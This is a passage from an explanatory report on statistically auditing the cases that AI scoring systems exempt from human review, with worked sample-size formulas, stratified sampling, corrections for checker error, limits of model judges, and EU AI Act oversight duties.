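Radiologists did read the scans in the last two rows, so those rates show roughly what a hospital would miss if it stopped reading them. One rate is seven times the other, partly because the researchers counted cancers differently. Bernstein and colleagues included 19 cancers that radiologists had missed, while Eisemann and colleagues have so far reported only cancers that radiologists found.

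The unit used to count errors also affects which rates can be compared. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI programs that write up medical consultations, found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in an earlier study that also counted by note. The researchers decline to compare their figure with rates per sentence or per case. They also treat a type of error that nobody looked for as unmeasured rather than as zero.

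Checking more reviewed cases cannot replace sampling unreviewed ones. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two versions of the unreviewed cases, one with no errors and one in which every case is an error. An auditor who looks only at reviewed cases sees the same evidence in both. Any upper limit the auditor sets on the number of errors must also hold in the second version, so the only safe limit is the total number of unreviewed cases.

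### How many cases to check

In the simplest audit, an institution picks n unreviewed cases at random and checks them. If k of them contain errors, the estimated false omission rate is e = k/n, with a standard error of about

√(e(1 − e) / n).

Suppose again that software passes 80,000 outputs and 2% of them are wrong. A sample of 300 would contain about six errors. That count is compatible with a true error rate from 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 600 to 3,400 errors among the 80,000 outputs.

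If the sample contains no errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is far too optimistic. The exact upper limit, with 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 300 clean checks the limit is about 1%, so the pile of 80,000 could still contain 800 errors.

Ruling out smaller numbers of errors takes far more checks. An auditor would need about 2,900 checks that find no errors to rule out 80 errors in the 80,000 unreviewed cases, and about 25,000 to rule out eight. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no design can do much better when the unreviewed cases contain no errors, even if the auditor picks each case based on earlier results and also checks every reviewed case.

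Testing several thresholds weakens the guarantee. If a bank tries ten thresholds on separate samples of 300 and picks one whose sample had no errors, the limit for that threshold rises from 1% to about 1.8%, because with ten samples it is more likely that at least one has no errors by luck. The bank also needs a fresh sample after changing its model. If it used the first sample to find and fix the model's errors, the new model will look better on that sample than it really is.

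Sampling becomes impractical when errors are as rare as missed cancers. At a false omission rate of 0.12%, a radiologist would expect one cancer in every 840 unread scans. To estimate that rate to within half its value, a hospital with a large pile would need

(1.96 / 0.5)² × (1 − e) / e ≈ 13,000 scans.

At 50 scans an hour, rereading would take 260 hours to find about 15 cancers. It would also miss many cancers that are hard or impossible to see, such as the 19 that radiologists missed the first time. Screening programmes therefore rely on follow-up.

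### Whether random checks waste auditors' time

In *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding*, Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues (2025) favour targeted checks over random sampling in internal auditing. They worked with Sweden's government pensions board, which serves 1.1 million employees and pensioners. Their model estimates how likely each record is to be wrong, and auditors check only those most likely to be. The researchers call random sampling an inefficient use of auditors' time because it finds errors only at the rate they occur in the records overall. They accept that it covers all the data, avoids too narrow a focus and may fit audit standards better.

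Following the score makes sense if the aim is to find as many errors as possible, but an auditor who follows only the score can't learn what it misses. An institution can pursue both aims while letting few additional errors through. In the example above, people review 20,000 low-confidence outputs a month and catch 0.12 errors per review, or 2,400 errors in total. Moving 25 of those reviews to random checks of unreviewed outputs would let through about three more errors a month and provide 300 random checks a year.

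### When the checkers make mistakes

These sample sizes assume that checkers recognise every error they see. A perfect checker needs to review 59 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error when 5% of cases are wrong. If the checker misses half of the errors, the number rises to about 119, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on flaws in tests of AI agents. If checkers catch only 44% of errors, as the experts did in the study of teaching videos, 300 checks that find no errors cannot rule out an error rate of 2.3%, or about 1,800 errors in 80,000 cases.

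Checkers also raise false alarms. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a correction for both kinds of mistake. Written in terms of errors, let d be the share of errors that checkers catch and f the share of correct cases that they wrongly reject. They will then report an error rate of de + f(1 − e), so the true rate is

e = (reported rate − f) / (d − f).

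Suppose one case in 1,000 is wrong, checkers catch 60% of errors, and they wrongly reject 1% of correct cases. They will report an error rate of about 1.06%, more than ten times the true rate. Checking each reported error again would remove most of the false alarms with little extra work, but it wouldn't recover the errors that checkers missed. To correct for those, the institution has to estimate d, the share of errors that checkers catch, using cases for which a panel has settled the right answer. A larger audit sample doesn't reduce the uncertainty in d.

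### Dividing the sample into groups

A stratified sample takes a separate random sample from each part of the pile. If group j makes up a share wⱼ of the pile, and a share eⱼ of its nⱼ checked cases are wrong, the overall estimate and its approximate standard error are

e = Σ wⱼeⱼ

standard error = √( Σ wⱼ² eⱼ(1 − eⱼ) / nⱼ ).

Suppose 4,000 of the 80,000 outputs come from handwritten forms and 1,000 of those are wrong, while the other 76,000 contain 600 errors. The table shows how precisely 400 checks would estimate the total of 1,600 errors.

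| How the 400 checks are divided | Handwritten | Other | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 380 | 560 errors |
| In proportion to group size | 20 | 380 | 520 errors |
| Equally | 200 | 200 | 490 errors |
| Neyman allocation | 82 | 318 | 420 errors |

Neyman allocation makes each group's sample size proportional to wⱼ√(eⱼ(1 − eⱼ)), where wⱼ is the group's share of cases and eⱼ is its error rate. Larger groups get more checks, and so do groups with error rates closer to 50%, because those rates are the hardest to estimate. A simple random sample would need about 700 checks to be as precise. The Neyman sample would also include about 20 errors on handwritten forms, enough to show where the problem lies, compared with about five in the simple random sample.

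Nobody knows the error rates before the audit, but a small pilot sample can provide rough estimates. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes a pilot in which people read 350 LinkedIn records without seeing a Qwen model's labels. They found 62 records that the model had missed and eight that it had wrongly flagged. After weighting, there were 22 misses for every false positive. Misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the resulting bias in the study's statistics, so the researchers' rule was to check more unflagged records next. When they combined the model with a rule based on location, that share fell to 51%, and both flagged and unflagged records needed more checks.

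A pilot can also be too small to give a useful estimate. In a simulation from the same paper, misses caused 12% of the bias, but the estimate was 45% after 400 checks and still 21% after 1,500. However, 1,500 checks were enough for the method to correctly direct further checks to the flagged records.

### Sampling by confidence score

An institution can also use confidence scores to form the groups, even if the scores are badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues show that this works because the scores only determine which group each answer belongs to. Reviewers estimate each group's accuracy by checking a random sample from it, and the size of each group is known exactly. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right only 60% of the time, the sample will show that. The overall estimate is more precise when the groups differ in accuracy, but it is unbiased even if they don't.

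The researchers tested this on 8,000 text questions from MMLU-Pro and 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro, all with known answers. Models chose an answer to each question and gave a probability from 1 to 100 that it was right. The researchers then sorted the answers into five confidence bands, merged any band with fewer than 25 answers, and simulated 5,000 audits for each audit size and method. GPT-5.5 got 80.54% of the text questions right. The table shows how far the estimate from an audit of 200 answers typically was from that figure.

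| How the 200 labels are divided | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equally between bands | 4.56 points |
| Simple random sample (calculated from the accuracy) | about 2.8 points |
| In proportion to band size | 2.46 points |
| Neyman allocation with the true accuracies | 2.41 points |

Equal allocation did worse than not dividing the answers, and was about as precise as a simple random sample of 75, because most answers fell into a few bands. If 90% of answers are in the top band, splitting 200 checks equally between five bands covers only 40 answers from that band, while a proportional split covers 180. With the handwritten forms, an equal split beat a proportional one because the small group contained most of the errors. Proportional allocation is the safer choice when an auditor doesn't know which groups contain the errors.

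The gain over simple random sampling was modest. A simple random sample of about 250 answers would have matched the proportional sample. The scores were more useful for making sure the audit covered every band than for saving labour.

Real auditors can't use the Neyman row, because they don't know the true accuracies. Choi and colleagues therefore also tried a two-stage audit, which checks ten answers per band and uses the results to divide up the remaining labels. The auditor then has to keep the two stages apart. If a band has N answers, of which m were in the pilot and x of those were right, its estimated accuracy is

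(x + (N − m) × accuracy in the second stage) / N.

Pooling the pilot checks with the later ones would bias the result. A band that by chance showed no errors in the pilot would get few further checks, so its pilot result would count for too much.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On the image questions, all eight models were overconfident, with average confidence exceeding accuracy by between 10.1 percentage points (Claude Sonnet 5) and 59.6 points. The models had to answer briefly, with a justification of at most 30 words, and newer models may do better. The benchmarks also have indisputable answers, which auditors of legal documents or bank alerts seldom have.

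These simulations covered all of a model's answers, but the same method works on unreviewed cases alone. A company that accepts every value with a confidence score above 0.90 could divide the accepted values by document type and by score band, such as 0.90 to 0.95 and 0.95 to 0.99.

### Why a second model seldom replaces human checks

A company can have another model judge most of the answers. People label a small set to measure the judge's error rates. The judge then marks thousands more, and the correction for imperfect checkers turns its verdicts into an estimate of accuracy. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers, which gave 56 pairings on each benchmark. The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six pairings on the text questions and in none on the image questions.

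The judges' overall accuracy was often high, but many of them accepted too many wrong answers. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. It gives the correct verdict 84% of the time. It rejects 12% of all answers, and the correction gives

(0.12 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.20,

which is the true error rate. But if people had measured the judge's catch rate as 35% instead of 40%, the estimate would be 23%. Measuring the catch rate with a standard error of five points takes 96 wrong answers, and people would have to check about 480 answers to find that many. Those 480 checks would already give the model's error rate with a standard error of 1.8 points, without any judge.

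The real results were similar. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet the method needed about four times as many human labels as simple random sampling. GPT-5.5 did best, cutting the number of labels by about 31% when it judged Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. These figures overstate the judges' benefit because they leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure the catch rate.

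A judge may still be useful for finding individual errors if people confirm them. Running it many times helps only with errors that it sometimes notices. If it notices an error in 5% of readings, 20 readings will all miss it 36% of the time. At 0.1%, they will all miss it 98% of the time. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports a test of automated auditing in which 57 of 110 defects had never been flagged. Using six families of models and 40 readings reduced that to 32. Some of the 32 may be debatable, because raters considered many of the specifications too vague to settle what was correct. But different models evidently miss some of the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that an unreviewed case is correct.

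### Blind rereading and planted cases

To find reviewers' mistakes, which random samples of unreviewed cases miss, an institution can mix reviewed and unreviewed cases and have someone read them all without knowing the scores or earlier decisions. The Broiler Chicken protocol does this in litigation. *Governance by Evidence* (2025) used a blind check on software that had classified material from 19,405 publications. A person checked a weighted sample of 1,000 without seeing the software's labels or reasons. As a result, the researchers multiplied one of their main counts by 0.415, which removed more than half of the software's apparent finds.

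A blind reader can still share a misunderstanding with the original reviewers, or be unable to see the error at all.

An institution can also plant cases whose right answer it already knows, which is much more efficient when real positives are rare. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a test set of 220 women with 95 cancers. At the rate in the San Francisco data, a hospital would need about 12,500 ordinary scans to collect that many. At least one first reader missed 15 of the cancers, and the AI missed eight. Six of the 15 were lobular cancers, a type that made up 16% of the whole set. The tumours the AI missed were about a third smaller than average.

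But screening had originally found all 95 cancers, so the set contained no interval cancers, the kind that screening misses. In the Norwegian study of a million scans, a far larger share of interval cancers than of screen-detected cancers received low scores. A hospital that planted only screen-detected cancers would therefore think its threshold much safer than it is.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari suggest also testing altered versions of known positives. For example, a law firm could reword a relevant e-mail, or a bank could split a suspicious transfer into smaller ones. If the software flags every one of 60 such cases, its miss rate on cases of that kind is under 5%, with 95% confidence. The result doesn't cover alterations that the testers didn't think of.

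Planted cases can also expose faults in the rules for using a score. Merrill could have fed its system an invented customer who triggered a small alert every few months. This would have shown that retiring old alerts hid slow patterns. Planted cases can also test reviewers' attention, as long as reviewers can't tell them from real ones.

### Outcomes, subgroups and drift

Later outcomes such as interval cancers can reveal errors that no reader could have seen, but they are only as complete as the follow-up. Bernstein and colleagues included only women with at least 12 months of follow-up in the same health system, and counted a woman as cancer-free if she was diagnosed after those 12 months. They counted 49 cancers, and would probably have counted more with two years of follow-up. In money laundering, institutions never learn most outcomes.

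Comparing subgroups is the best way to detect a score that predicts the wrong thing, if the institution has an independent measure of the outcome it cares about. Obermeyer's team had laboratory results, and Elzayn's had random tax audits. Without such a measure, the comparison can only show that the groups differ. Comparing subgroups also takes more checks than estimating one overall error rate. A group that makes up 5% of the unreviewed cases contributes about 15 cases to a random sample of 300. If all 15 are clean, the group's error rate could be as high as 18%.

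Drift checks look for changes over time in the inputs, the scores or the share of cases above the threshold. They need no human labels, so a company can run them daily, and they can quickly reveal a new scanner or invoice layout. They can't detect an error that has been there from the start, and they can miss changes that cancel each other out, as the update to Transpara showed. Bernstein and colleagues advise hospitals to choose the period carefully when testing thresholds on old data, because technology, cancer rates and workflow all change.

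Detecting a change in the error rate itself requires many human checks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, an institution needs about 2,300 random checks before the change and another 2,300 after it. At 300 checks a month, the second set would take about eight months.

### Overrides and complaints

Many institutions already record how often staff override a score. In PRAIM, the software labelled 262,055 scans normal, and radiologists sent 13,486 of them (about 5%) to a consensus conference. Only 45 of those women, about one in 300, turned out to have cancer, so the override rate is a poor measure of how often the label was wrong. The rate will also fall if reviewers come to trust the score more, and the software will then appear to have improved.

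Reviewers can override scores only in the cases they review, and complaints seldom reveal the errors in the rest. Overrides and complaints are both worth investigating because they can point to particular faults, but neither can be used to estimate a false omission rate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight and monitoring of "high-risk" systems, but most of these duties do not yet apply as of December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main ones to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which usually includes mammography software. For systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date, the duties will apply only if the design later changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must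 comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* includes credit scoring, eligibility for public benefits and healthcare, and emergency triage. It does not include invoice processing or banks' monitoring for money laundering, and its entry on justice covers courts and dispute resolution, not a law firm's document review. Under a recital reproduced by the institute, systems built for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems.

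The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and override an output. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to appoint competent overseers and monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following existing financial-services rules on governance. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier say that responsibility for automation bias is divided asymmetrically between providers and users.

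The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027.

None of these articles explicitly requires anyone to sample unreviewed cases, though a provider's instructions or the Commission's guidance could. Organisations must keep a system's logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for a screening programme, which may need to match a cancer with a score from two years earlier. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets organisations process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it doesn't oblige users of high-risk systems to look for bias.

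### Matching the audit to the problem

The law therefore leaves the choice of audit largely to the institution, and the right choice depends on which of the four kinds of misallocated review it suspects. For example, sampling unreviewed cases does little to detect reviewers who defer to the score, and rereading reviewed cases won't show that a threshold exempts too many cases from review.

| Method | Score ranks cases poorly | Threshold in the wrong place | Score predicts the wrong thing | Reviewers defer to the score |
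|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of unreviewed cases | Yes, unless errors are very rare | Yes, unless errors are very rare | Only if checkers judge the real goal | No |
| Stratified sample across scores and case types | Yes, and shows where | Yes | Only if checkers judge the real goal | No |
| Blind second review of reviewed cases | No | Only if too many cases get review | Only if checkers judge the real goal | Yes |
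| Second model as judge | Sometimes, if people confirm the errors | Sometimes, if people confirm the errors | No | Sometimes |
| Planted test cases | For known kinds of case | For known kinds of case | Rarely | Yes, if reviewers can't recognise them |
| Later outcomes | Yes, but slowly | Yes, but slowly | Yes, if the outcome is the real goal | Shows misses but not their cause |
| Comparison by subgroup | Yes, if it differs between groups | Yes, if groups need different thresholds | Yes, with an independent measure | Only if it differs between groups |
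| Drift checks | Only if scores or inputs change | Only if scores or inputs change | No | No |
| Overrides and complaints | Occasional leads | Occasional leads | Occasional leads | No |
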